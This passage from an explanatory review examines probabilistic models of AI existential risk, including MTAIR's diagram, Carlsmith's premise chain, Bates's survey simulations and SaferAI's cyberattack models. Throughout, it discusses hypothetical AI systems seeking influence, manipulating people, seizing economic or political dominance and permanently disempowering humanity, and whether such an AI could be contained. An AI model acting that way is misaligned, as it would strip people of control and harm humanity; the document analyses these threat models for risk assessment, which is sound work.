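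Influence-seeking appears twice on this path. It makes bad behaviour harder to correct, and it gives the HLMI a reason to pursue dominance. Some invented numbers show why this matters. Take the arrival of HLMI as given, leave out human misuse, and suppose there is a 50% chance that HLMI seeks influence:

| | Seeks influence | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Course correction fails | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| HLMI pursues dominance if able | 1 | 0 |

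Suppose also that alignment in advance fails half the time and that the HLMI can achieve dominance 40% of the time, whether or not it seeks influence. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 8%. Averaged over both columns, course correction fails half the time and the HLMI pursues dominance half the time. Multiplying those averages instead gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 5%. A careful estimator using a simple chain could also reach 8%, but would have to remember the connection that the diagram shows.

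### Half of the world economy

Nobody knows how large a lead a project would need to dominate the world. The team thought an overwhelming economic advantage might be unnecessary. Hitler first gained control of Germany largely by manipulating its political system, and Napoleon built his Grande Armée during his conquest of Europe, not before it. But if an HLMI couldn't manipulate people effectively, it might need direct control of a large share of the world's resources.

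To get an upper limit, the team imagined a project that never attacks or manipulates anyone and just grows until it produces more than 50% of world GDP. The model uses the project's size when it develops HLMI and its estimated growth rate to calculate how long it needs to pass 50%. If the project's lead over its competitors is longer than this, the model counts an economic takeover. The team treated 50% as enough, but a project's power does not change abruptly when its share passes from 49% to 51%.

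The 50% threshold may not matter very much. Suppose a project starts with 0.1% of world output and doubles in size every year while the rest of the world grows by 3% a year. It reaches 10% of world output after about 7 years, 50% after 10 and 90% after 14. If it doubles every month instead, it reaches 50% in about ten months. Moving the threshold to 10% or 90% changes the required lead by about a third, while switching from yearly to monthly doubling divides it by more than twelve. The growth rate is also at least as hard to predict as the threshold. The team suggested naively assuming that the project would grow about as fast as the economy does after HLMI arrives.

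A project that meets the limit has probably taken over, but one that falls far short might still succeed through manipulation, theft or new weapons. A separate node is meant to cover those possibilities, and no economic threshold helps to estimate it.

### Losing control without a single winner

The map's other red module, "Loss of Control", covers catastrophes in which no project or coalition dominates. The team distinguished three outcomes. Two were inspired by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like*, and the third by an essay that uses the god Moloch as a symbol of destructive competition.

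| Outcome | What happens | Is HLMI misaligned? | Must society depend on AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-rolling catastrophe | AI systems pursue imperfect substitutes for what people want and push civilisation irreversibly off course | Yes | Probably |
| Correlated automation failure | Many AI systems seek influence and together take power from people | Yes | Probably |
| Extreme Moloch | AI systems give people what they ask for, but competition between people destroys most of what they value | Not necessarily | No |

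Dependence on AI matters to the outcomes involving misaligned AI because people who could manage without the systems might turn them off or recover after a collapse. Dependence is more likely if companies gain a lot by removing humans from decisions and if HLMI greatly speeds up the economy. Extreme Moloch doesn't require dependence, since people could compete destructively using AI they were free to abandon.

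These distinctions make it easier to compare Carlsmith's number with other people's. His chain covers correlated automation failure but not Extreme Moloch, and it covers a slow-rolling catastrophe only if the systems seek power. A person who gives a much higher total than Carlsmith may agree with all six of his credences but count more outcomes.

The team admitted that this part of the map was crude. They thought its logic was too binary for the subject, both in treating the outcomes as separate and in linking causes to effects too strictly. They left out worlds that contain both aligned and misaligned HLMI, and the possibility of recovering from a temporary loss of control. They also didn't model the catastrophes themselves, only the points after which catastrophe becomes very likely.

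Leaving out recovery makes the danger look greater and removes the question on which the superforecasters were much more hopeful than Carlsmith. Leaving out mixed worlds could bias the answer in either direction, because aligned systems might help contain misaligned ones or might fail to stop a single rogue system of the kind Harms described.

### Sorting cards before giving numbers

Some disagreements are about the structure of the diagram, so the team can't just ask experts for a probability for each variable, combine their answers, and have software calculate the outcomes by drawing values at random many times. For example, one person may think AI will be aligned by default, while another thinks almost no possible AI is aligned. Averaging their answers would produce a model that neither accepts.

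People may also use the same word for different things. The team's example was whether mesa-optimisers will emerge. Researchers disagree about what counts as one, and people who aren't already worried about the problem may be unable to answer, so most survey answers would come from people who are. Similarly, one of Carlsmith's reviewers couldn't tell which futures counted as disempowerment.

The team therefore planned to begin with "pile sorting", a method from sociology and anthropology. An expert receives cards with AI safety terms and groups them in whatever way seems useful, explaining the choices aloud. The expert can add missing terms and copy cards that belong in more than one group. An interviewer asks how the expert understands a term, why some cards belong together, and whether other people would agree. Comparing the results should show where experts think about the subject differently,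 before anyone asks them for a probability.

When the team described this plan in 2021, they had tried pile sorting among themselves but not with outside experts. Long discussion was the only clear way they had found to summarise the results. They also weren't sure whom to ask later, because the people who understand a question best may be worse at forecasting than skilled generalists.

For the numerical stage, the project's researchers planned to ask people for each estimate and how confident they were in it. They also wanted to include what they called meta-uncertainties, such as the unreliability of long-term forecasts and the possibility that the model's structure was wrong. Someone who thinks long-term forecasts are nearly worthless could then give the model's conclusions less weight without changing every probability in it.

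The team acknowledged that the map might be more valuable than any numbers they could add to it. They were also unsure whether the sorting exercise would teach them much, and left both questions open until they had more feedback.

### What received numbers

*Could humans lose control over advanced AI?*, a page by the maker of the Analytica software, describes the work that led to the 2022 report as qualitative. In a second phase, Englander worked with Lonnie Chrisman and Max Henrion, two of the company's executives, to quantify "some elements" of the forecasts, risks and effects of interventions. This work included a version of Carlsmith's six-premise argument in Analytica. That argument is far smaller than the 2021 map, so its probabilities are not an estimate of the map's red outcomes.

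In *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of his 2025 thesis, Valentin Jakob Meyer writes that the MTAIR team gathered probabilities through structured expert interviews and tested which ones mattered most. However, the team's 2021 posts describe expert elicitation as a plan. Meyer also roughly estimates that turning one argument into a formal model took 200 to 400 hours of expert work, and this labour was his main reason for trying to automate the process.

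### Turning texts into networks automatically

The thesis *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) presents AMTAIR, a system that uses language models to turn written arguments into Bayesian networks. A language model first reads a text and lists its main variables, with causes indented beneath their effects. The program then generates a question for every probability the network needs, and the language model answers from the text or makes an estimate. Other software assembles the answers into an interactive diagram.

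AMTAIR's arrows represent causal relationships, unlike many of MTAIR's. The network needs causal arrows to predict what a policy would do, but this requires the language model to identify which connections in an argument are causal.

Meyer tested the system mainly on Carlsmith's report. According to *AMTAIR*, his chapter on the system's design, the resulting network has 23 variables and 29 arrows, and the program generated more than 100 questions about probabilities. Carlsmith assigned credences to only six premises, so the language model had to infer many of the answers. The finished diagram does not clearly distinguish Carlsmith's numbers from the model's.

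The thesis also contains two summaries of Carlsmith's argument that differ from each other and from the original. Meyer credits the version in his main text to MTAIR and gives another in the footnotes:

| Carlsmith's premise | Carlsmith | Main text of the thesis | Footnotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80%, for transformative AI this century | 65% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 95%, for AI that pursues objectives in the world | Absent |
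| Alignment much harder | 40% | 40%, for AI with incentives to seek power | 40% |
| *No equivalent* | – | – | 70%, for deploying misaligned systems |
| Power-seeking causes over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65%, for AI capable of an existential threat | 65% |
| Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 50%, for AI misaligned despite safety efforts | 40% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 65%, for catastrophic outcomes of power-seeking | 95% |
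| Product | 5.1% | 6.4% | 4.5% |

Meyer gives about 5% as the total for both versions. He notes that Carlsmith's paper exists in several versions with slightly different estimates, which could explain a changed number but not why the main text gives different claims. Carlsmith gave 40% to the claim that alignment is much harder, not to the claim that AI systems will have incentives to seek power. A reader who relied on the main text could reject a premise that Carlsmith never proposed.

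One of the network's numbers is also in the wrong place. In an excerpt from the network, *AMTAIR* gives a 20.8% probability of human disempowerment, a 95% chance that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, and no chance of catastrophe otherwise. Those figures imply a catastrophe probability of about 20%, but the excerpt gives 5%. Carlsmith's own figures put the probability of disempowerment at 5.4%, and 20.8% is the probability that his first three premises all hold. Someone, or the language model, seems to have assigned that figure to disempowerment by mistake.

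Even the system's small test case, with the variables rain, lawn sprinkler and wet grass, has such a mistake. Meyer's table lists a 45% chance that the sprinkler is on and a 32% chance that the grass is wet, but the conditional probabilities in the same table give the reverse, about 32% for the sprinkler and 45% for the grass. Software can catch such errors by recalculating every total from the conditional probabilities, but it can't check whether those probabilities represent what a text's author believes.

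Meyer uses the 70% figure for deployment to illustrate how the system could evaluate a policy. He supposes that mandatory safety certification would lower the chance of deploying misaligned systems from 70% to between 10% and 20%, and concludes that existential risk would fall from about 5% to about 1.2%. He attributes the 70% to Carlsmith, but none of Carlsmith's six premises covers this step. The estimated reduction in risk depends almost entirely on that figure and on Meyer's guess about how well certification would work.

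For comparison, Meyer asked two people with experience in argument analysis to extract networks from a paper on how current AI might contribute to existential risk. Each needed four to six hours, while AMTAIR needed less than two minutes. According to *The Validation Frontier*, an appendix to the thesis, the two people agreed on about 85% of the main causal relationships, but the correlation between their probabilities was only about 0.6. Some of their estimates differed by as much as 30 percentage points. The paper often used words such as "may", which one reader could take as 40% and another as 70%. Extracting the network faster doesn't solve this problem, because the text doesn't give the number.

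The evidence on AMTAIR's accuracy is weak. *The Validation Frontier* reports a score of 0.75 to 0.80 for recovering the structure of clear arguments, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and reports that 70% of the extracted probabilities were within 15 percentage points of expert estimates. It doesn't give the number of texts behind these results. In the design chapter, Meyer calls thorough validation future work and describes the results he would expect. AMTAIR may be useful for a first draft that an expert then checks, but its treatment of Carlsmith shows that the expert has to check the meaning of every premise as well as the arithmetic.

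### Finding disagreements in conversations

Other researchers have used language models to identify disagreements without asking people for probabilities. Koçak, Puranam and Truong's *Why They Disagree* (2026) analyses interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many prominent AI researchers. It uses several language models together to extract each speaker's conclusions and the premises behind them, and to label every premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim or a value judgment.

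The typical argument had five premises, and 76% of the conclusions relied on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. The language models filled in the unstated premises by assuming that each speaker meant to be coherent. About a third of causal claims were unstated, compared with fewer than a tenth of factual claims and forecasts. This makes the debate harder to map from what people have written or said, since some cruxes may be things nobody thought to mention. Two human coders checked the extracted arguments for a sample of 30 speakers.

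The language models compared 9,182 pairs of arguments about existential risk, each with one optimistic and one pessimistic argument, and classified the conclusions as incompatible in 82% of the pairs. The figure was 37% for AI's effect on jobs and 26% for its effect on human relationships. The pairs come from only 193 conclusions, so they are far from independent, but the difference between topics is large.

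Koçak and colleagues found that disagreements about existential risk came mainly from causal claims and forecasts. The AI researchers Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current AI can do. They disagree about how quickly capabilities will grow and whether people can recover from failures. Takeoff speed and course correction are central to MTAIR's map, so it matches this dispute fairly well, although its treatment of loss of control leaves out recovery.

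The finding that values play a small part seems to conflict with the superforecasters' sharp split over whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, but the two results may concern different futures. Hardly anyone defends human extinction on a podcast, but people can reasonably disagree about a future in which humanity survives and lives well without being in charge.

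## Simulations that treat the probabilities as uncertain

Carlsmith asked readers to hold his credences lightly, but a single figure such as 40% does not show how uncertain he was about it. Two simulations, one by members of the MTAIR project and the other by Alex Bates, replaced each figure with a probability distribution over what the estimate should be, which is known as second-order uncertainty. Bates, who has a background in health economics, concluded that people who multiply single figures overestimate the danger.

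### Carlsmith's argument in Analytica

Sammy Martin, Lonnie Chrisman and Aryeh Englander presented the MTAIR simulation, which runs in a web browser, in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* in August 2023. The user sets a probability for each of Carlsmith's six premises with a slider, or loads the answers of Carlsmith or any of his reviewers, and the software multiplies the probabilities. The team hoped this would help a polarised debate, and pointed to a model that had helped 20 of 22 organisations agree on what to do with the oil platforms off Santa Barbara after decades of deadlock. Those organisations could presumably measure more of what they disagreed about than people debating AI risk can.

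Users add uncertainty through a separate menu. For each premise, the program converts the reviewers' answers to log odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). On this scale 50% is 0, 90% is about 2.2 and 99% is about 4.6, with no upper or lower limit. The program fits a bell curve to the log odds and converts it back to probabilities. The result, a logit-normal distribution, can be very wide without going below 0% or above 100%. Its median is the reviewers' median answer, and its width on the log-odds scale matches the spread of their answers. The program then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each premise from its distribution, multiplies the six values, and repeats this many times.

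*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* contains several results, which come from different settings:

| Central value for each premise | Uncertainty added | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's own | None | 5% |
| Carlsmith's own | The same amount on every premise, at the top of the plotted range | Median about 0.75% |
| Median of all reviewers | Reviewers' spread | 10% of the distribution above 17%, and 5% above 27% |
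| Median of the selected reviewers | Reviewers' spread | Half of the distribution below 1%, and 10% above 15% |

The third row comes from an exceedance plot, which shows the share of the distribution above each level of risk. The fourth comes from a later graph of almost the same calculation. The post doesn't list the reviewers selected for that graph, so the change from 17% to 15% could come from a different selection or from random variation between runs.

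The second row is surprising because the median total falls to less than a sixth of what it was, even though Carlsmith's central estimate for every premise stays the same. The reviewers' figure also falls, from 9.15% with no spread to a median of about 1%. Bates had already found this effect and saw it as good news.

### Bates and the Fermi paradox

Bates's method came from the search for extraterrestrial life. The Drake equation estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying factors such as the share of suitable planets where life begins. Many people's guesses for these factors give a large number of civilisations, yet nobody has seen any sign of one. This conflict is called the Fermi paradox. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argued that it arises because people treat highly uncertain factors as if they were known. When Sandberg and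 his colleagues used realistic ranges for the factors, they found a substantial chance that no other intelligent life exists in the observable universe.

*Where is everybody?*, from Analytica's maker Lumina, retells their simplest example. Nine factors of 0.1 each give one civilisation per billion stars, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100. If instead each factor is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19, the average is still 100, but the chance of no civilisations is about 69%. Most combinations include several low values and give an empty galaxy, while a few give thousands of civilisations and keep the average up. In Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018), the blogger Scott Alexander made the same point with a coin flip in which God makes ten billion alien civilisations on heads and none on tails. The average is five billion, but seeing none only means that the coin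 landed tails.

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, which Bates wrote for a contest run by the FTX Future Fund, applied the same reasoning to AI. The fund put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if AGI was invented. Its question differed from Carlsmith's, so Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities that often discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. All 42 assumed that AGI would be invented, with no deadline, and Bates added a premise to exclude deliberate misuse.

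| Premise, assuming the ones above it | All 42 | 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AI much harder to build than attractive misaligned AI | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives it a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| It meets inputs that let it do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
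| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Total when asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Bates then created 5,000 artificial respondents. For each one, a program picked a random person's answer to the first question, another random person's answer to the second, and so on, and multiplied the six answers. Just over half of the products were below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or higher. Bates summarized them with the geometric mean of the odds, which multiplies all *n* odds together and takes the *n*th root. The result was equivalent to a probability of 1.6%.

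Bates's explanation was that high and low answers don't cancel out. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1%, and even certainty about the sixth premise can't raise that. Humanity therefore probably lives in a low-risk world, although the few dangerous worlds are very dangerous. Bates advised funders to prepare for both kinds and to spend much more on finding out which kind this is. Bates thought it would be most useful to study whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power, the question on which the experts were clearly more pessimistic than the other respondents.

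Open Philanthropy later gave the essay a $25,000 third prize in its own contest. Schukraft wrote in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument and conclusion in the winning entries.

### Why the median falls and the mean does not

Suppose two independent factors each have a probability that is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. In one version, they are premises that must both come true for catastrophe to occur. In the other, they are safeguards that must both succeed to prevent it.

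| First factor | Second factor | Risk if catastrophe needs both | Risk if safety needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| **Mean** | | **0.25** | **0.75** |
| **Median** | | **0.09** | **0.91** |

Someone who used 0.5 for each factor would get 0.25 and 0.75, the same as the means. The uncertainty moves only the medians, down in the first version and up in the second. If the lower median were a reason for optimism, a pessimist could list what has to go right and use the same uncertainty to argue the opposite. Martin, Chrisman and Englander argued that being less sure of one's beliefs doesn't make the world safer.

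The gap between the mean and the median grows with the number of premises. For six independent premises of this kind, the product has a mean of 1.6% and a median of 0.07%. More than half of that mean comes from the case in which all six probabilities are 0.9, which has a 1 in 64 chance of occurring.

A rearranged definition of covariance explains why the mean stays put:

E[*xy*] = E[*x*]E[*y*] + cov(*x*, *y*)

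E stands for the mean, and the covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. If they are independent, the covariance is zero and the mean of the product equals the product of the means, however wide the spread. If the two premises share a hidden cause and are always both 0.1 or both 0.9, the covariance is 0.16 and the mean rises from 0.25 to 0.41. If one is always 0.9 when the other is 0.1, the product is always 0.09. For the two safeguards, a shared cause instead lowers the average risk, from 0.75 to 0.59.

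A careful person's credence in each premise, given that the earlier ones are true, already allows for a shared cause, because each premise that comes true raises the credence in the next. A simulation loses this link if it draws each premise's probability independently from a pool of different people's answers. The MTAIR team thought the covariances were probably not zero, but their model treats them as zero.

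The same issue arises for the four survival stories of Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, which all have to fail for humanity to be destroyed. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that for someone with no reason to favour any answer, the relationships between these stories make destruction more likely than it first appears. For example, if a common cause sets all four failure rates to 0.1 or all four to 0.9, with equal probability, the risk of destruction is about 33%. If the stories fail independently, each half the time, the risk is 6%.

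Two details of the MTAIR team's account need qualifying. Skewed distributions can raise the median of a product, although the team wrote that it falls whatever the distributions' shape. If each of two premises has a 90% chance of being 0.55 and a 10% chance of being 0.05, the mean product is still 0.25, but the median is about 0.30. The mean in their software also falls slightly as the uncertainty grows, because the program keeps each input's median fixed. Widening an input's distribution then moves its mean towards 50%, lowering it if the median is 95% and raising it if the median is 40%. With unlimited uncertainty, every premise would average 50% and the total would be 1.6%, whatever Carlsmith's original estimates were.

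### Counting aliens and judging a risk

The probability that we are alone in the galaxy is the share of the distribution for the number of other civilisations that lies below one. Uncertainty about the factors puts more of that distribution at the low end, so it makes an empty galaxy more likely. A forecast of catastrophe, by contrast, is a single probability. If a person thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 3% or 33%, their probability of catastrophe is the average, 18%, as one reader told Bates.

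Both cases follow the same rule, which is to calculate the probability of the event for each possible set of factors and then average those probabilities. For aliens, the event is that there are none, which is nearly certain in most of the combinations and nearly impossible in the rest. Starting from the average *number* of civilisations gives the wrong answer because that number isn't a probability. In Carlsmith's chain, each product is already the probability of the event, so the products only need to be averaged.

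Another reader used a bet to show the problem with the geometric mean. You win if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, but you don't know which. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, and the mean is 25%. With a 25% chance, you should accept a bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose, because it earns $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, which would lead you to turn the bet down.

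In the discussion that followed, Bates expressed only a weak preference for the geometric mean of 1.6% and said that the distribution was the important result. To explain why, Bates described buying a house with a 10% chance of fire each year, then learning from a builder that a bad electrician wired some of the houses in the area. Those houses have a 50% risk and the others have a 1% risk, so it is worth finding out who wired the house before deciding whether to sell it or stop worrying.

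That is a good reason to care about second-order uncertainty. The MTAIR team gave a similar reason, that the spread shows how much new information might change a belief. But this reasoning works for the house because there is a fact to discover and the builder knows how the risk depends on it. Bates's survey has only people's answers, and if 30% of respondents think containment would be easy, it doesn't follow that there is a 30% chance it would be.

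### Shuffled answers

The most damaging objection to Bates's method was that it combines different people's opinions into single artificial respondents. A reader imagined two people, Aida, who gives each of the six premises 10%, and Bjorn, who gives each 99%. Her answers multiply to one in a million and his to about 94%, so someone who trusts them equally should say 47%. If a program picks Aida's or Bjorn's answer at random for each premise, the mean product is 2.6%. Most of the artificial respondents agree with Aida about some premises and Bjorn about others, a combination neither would find plausible.

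Bates recognised this as the strongest argument against the method. The survey answers were more correlated than chance would explain, but Bates thought the correlations too limited to overturn the result. At readers' suggestion, Bates also calculated the averages in other ways:

| Calculation from the same survey | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Average each question, then multiply | 9.7% | 18.7% |
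| Shuffle the answers, multiply, then average | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then average | 17.3% | 2.3% |

In the first column, the top two figures are nearly equal, as the covariance formula predicts for independent draws. Keeping each person's answers together raises the mean to 17.3%, so shuffling the answers removes almost half of the estimated risk. Bates thought an error of that size was tolerable when opinions differ by orders of magnitude. But it mattered for the original contest, because the Future Fund regarded a move from 15% to 7% as a major change.

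The survey respondents' direct answers were much higher on average than the products of their own stage probabilities, a discrepancy the essay doesn't discuss. The geometric mean of odds gives 23.2% for the direct answers and 2.3% for the products. Bates considered the respondents consistent because the 23.2% was close to 18.7%, the product of the average stage probabilities. Missing answers and a few tiny products may account for some of the difference. The rest would mean that many respondents either gave stage probabilities that were too low or didn't believe what their own chain implied, much like Kokotajlo, who put his total well above the product of his six answers.

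Extreme answers also strongly affected the result. When Bates, at another reader's request, dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Extreme answers could distort the curves in the MTAIR model in the same way. In the published reviews, Thorstad's estimate of 0.1% for the alignment premise roughly doubles the spread of answers on the log-odds scale.

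### Disagreement between people and doubt within one

Both simulations use disagreement among people to represent uncertainty. The MTAIR team read their exceedance plot as showing that about 5% of experts put the risk above 27%. Three of the twelve reviewers who published their answers (25%) did. Half of the totals in the fitted distribution are below 1%, while only four of the twelve reviewers gave totals that low. The model varies the probability of each premise separately, so it produces few simulated people as consistently worried as Lifland, Kokotajlo or Soares, and too many who are optimistic about at least one premise.

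Using all of one randomly chosen reviewer's probabilities in each run would fix this. The results would then have the same mean and median as the reviewers' stated totals, about 17% and just under 3%. Someone with no idea which reviewer to trust might reasonably adopt the 17%, but calculating that figure requires no curve fitting, and it still depends on whom Open Philanthropy asked.

Even a perfect record of how people disagree can't show how unsure each person is. One of Bates's readers described two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, so a survey would record the same answer from each. The first thinks the outcome depends on something like a coin flip in 2040, which no research can predict. The second thinks alignment is either easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or hard, with a 1% chance, and can't tell which. Research might move the second person's estimate close to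 0% or 100%, but it wouldn't change the first person's.

The spread can also be too wide or too narrow. A commenter on *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* complained that people interpret each of the six propositions differently. If so, some of the fitted spread comes from people answering different questions rather than disagreeing about the same one. Fitting a curve to the answers of Kauk's 241 language models would create the opposite problem, because the curve would be narrow even if the models all shared the same error.

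One option in the software avoids these problems by letting users set the uncertainty around their own answers. This at least represents one person's doubt, but few people could say how wide the distribution around an estimate of, say, 40% should be.

### Weights for the outside view

The MTAIR model also tries to correct for the possibility that Carlsmith's whole argument is unreliable. An outside view is an estimate based on how similar cases or predictions turned out, not on the mechanism of this one. The team discussed five considerations:

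- **A second species.** Humans displaced other animals because they were more intelligent, and AI might displace humans in the same way. The argument goes back to Alan Turing in the 1950s, so people have had longer to criticise it than Carlsmith's.
- **Past predictions of doom.** Many well-argued predictions of catastrophe were wrong. Some may have been warnings of what would happen if nobody acted, which people then mistook for forecasts.
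- **The most important century.** It would be a remarkable coincidence to live at the turning point of history. On the other hand, economic growth is near its highest rate ever and can't continue at this pace for more than a few thousand years.
- **The record of futurism.** People who forecast the distant future from abstract concepts get little feedback about their mistakes.
- **The record of technology forecasts.** Predictions often exaggerate how much a new technology will change the world, and AI has had enthusiasts before.

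Dashed arrows in the diagram mark these considerations as things that should influence the user's thinking without entering the calculation directly. The user enters a credence for each of two outside-view approaches, from 0 for no risk to 1 for certain catastrophe, and sets their relative weights. Another weight determines how much Carlsmith's argument counts compared with the outside view, and further weights do the same for individual reviewers.

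Suppose the six premises give 5% and the user puts the outside view at 1%. In a plain weighted average, giving Carlsmith's argument three times the weight of the outside view produces 4%, and equal weights produce 3%. If the user is more persuaded by the second-species argument and enters 30% for the outside view, the same weightings produce about 11% and 17.5%. The outside-view numbers can therefore matter more than any of Carlsmith's premises, and the user has much less to base them on. Surveys and trends in computing can inform a 65% credence that APS systems are feasible by 2070, but they can't establish that one style of argument deserves three times the weight of another.

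Users may also count the same doubts twice. Carlsmith's credences already partly allow for the poor record of detailed predictions, so a user who loads them and then adds a sceptical outside view lowers the estimate again for the same reason.

The team called its outside-view approaches simplistic and the weighting a first attempt. Participants in a later workshop wanted equal weights, which would have given outside views more influence than the default did. They mentioned that financial markets did not seem to expect transformative AI soon and that few people had scrutinised the arguments about alignment. Those are reasons to give outside views more weight, but they don't favour one-to-one over two-to-one.

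### The workshop's criticisms

One of the model's three creators held the workshop with fellows of the PIBBSS research programme and posted a summary under *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*. Most of the criticisms concerned Carlsmith's premises, so treating the probabilities as uncertain would not address them.

The participants thought the trillion-dollar threshold did not naturally fit some routes to catastrophe. People might willingly hand power to a system that seems aligned, and it might gain resources legally. Another system might take over quietly through manipulation and economic pressure. Either could disempower humanity without first causing a trillion dollars of visible damage, so a user who took the damage premise literally would leave those cases out. It was also unclear whether spending on defence against AI should count towards the trillion.

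They objected that the alignment premise covers very different worlds. "Alignment is much harder" could describe a world where every system is misaligned, or one where careful developers have aligned systems and reckless competitors don't. In the second world, people could use the aligned systems for defence. To estimate the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, a person has to imagine and average over these worlds and others, including some with strong responses to warning shots and some with a takeoff too fast for any response. Several participants wanted separate questions about how likely developers are to build misaligned systems and how hard it is to build aligned ones. This would make later answers easier to interpret but lengthen the chain.

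They also found "advanced capabilities" too vague and suggested asking about specific skills, such as hacking or spreading propaganda. The order in which a system gains skills could matter. A system that understands its situation before it can plan well might try to manipulate people and fail, which would give an early warning. A system with dangerous technical skills but little understanding of the world might still design and release a biological weapon.

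Finally, the chain leaves out structural risks, in which rapid technological or social change leads to catastrophe even though no AI system seeks power. The project's 2021 map included one such outcome, Extreme Moloch. The calculation two years later left it out because it was based on Carlsmith's premises, which in effect treats the probability of that outcome as exactly zero, with no uncertainty.

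Commenters on the post also debated whether this was a model at all. The economist Tyler Cowen had complained that after about 20 years of debate, nobody had produced a mathematical model of how AI would end the world. One commenter thought the MTAIR model might satisfy him, but another expected him to want a model that explained how AI companies, regulators, hackers and the AI systems themselves would respond to their incentives. A defender of the model replied that nobody would use equations to estimate the chance of a war over Taiwan, and that consulting experts and running war games made more sense. That is a fair defence of asking for judgments, but the thousands of random draws only vary people's opinions about the six premises and don't simulate an AI system or anyone trying to stop it.

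## Cyberattack risk models and the dispute over breaking questions into parts

Carlsmith's premises concern events that have never happened, so every number in his chain is somebody's judgment. A model of AI-assisted cyberattacks can instead start from measurements, because cyberattacks are frequent and police, government agencies and security companies publish figures on them. SaferAI, the organisation behind Touzet and colleagues' paper on risk modelling, described a general method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) used that method to build nine models of attacks by people with AI tools.

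These models estimate annual damage in dollars rather than the risk of existential catastrophe, but they use Carlsmith's technique of splitting a hard question into easier ones and multiplying the answers. A reader of SaferAI's work has argued that asking the hard question directly would be better.

### The reactor study as a precedent

SaferAI took its inspiration from the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also known as WASH-1400, and recounts the study's history in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, the post that introduced its cyber models. American regulators had long argued that even the worst reactor accident would have practically no consequences, because physical barriers would contain the radiation. In 1966 experts realised that a core meltdown in a large reactor could breach those barriers. Regulators then had to argue that such accidents were sufficiently unlikely, which required probabilities.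 One adviser asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Critics attacked the finished study, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partially rejected it in 1979.

SaferAI thinks the study was worth doing even though its totals were disputed. Plant operators had to write down assumptions that nobody had stated before, so reviewers could dispute them one at a time. The Commission was later able to set a limit of one in 10,000 per reactor per year on the chance of core damage. The study also found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had focused on, and the accident at Three Mile Island began with such minor events.

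A limit on harm also lets people use experience to correct their estimates. If 400 reactors ran at the Commission's limit, one of them would suffer core damage every 25 years on average, so several accidents in a decade would show that the estimated risk was too low. AI companies mostly set limits on what their models can do instead. One of OpenAI's thresholds is whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. SaferAI objects that such wording is open to interpretation, and that a company that never estimates the harm can't tell whether its safeguards reduce it enough.

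### A baseline without AI

Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. Murray and colleagues graded attackers on a five-level scale that runs from hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. They discarded unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists sabotaging critical infrastructure, along with near-duplicates and attacks in which AI would make little difference. After several rounds of discussion with four cybersecurity experts, they settled on nine:

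- invoice fraud by amateurs;
- theft of data for extortion;
- theft of passwords for sale to other criminals;
- flooding a company's systems with traffic to make them unavailable;
- ransomware against small companies;
- ransomware against large companies;
- sabotage of small infrastructure operators;
- sabotage of large infrastructure operators;
- espionage by a leading state.

The ransomware and sabotage scenarios come in pairs so the team could examine whether AI helps the same attackers take on bigger targets.

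For every scenario, the model calculates

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The probability of success is itself calculated as a premise chain. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network, gaining greater access rights and moving between machines. The team included a tactic only if failing at it would ruin the attack, and multiplied the probabilities of success. To keep the questions simple, they asked for the probability of succeeding at each tactic given only success at the one before it. That is enough if nobody can reach a tactic without succeeding at all the earlier ones, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers vary the order and use some tactics several times.

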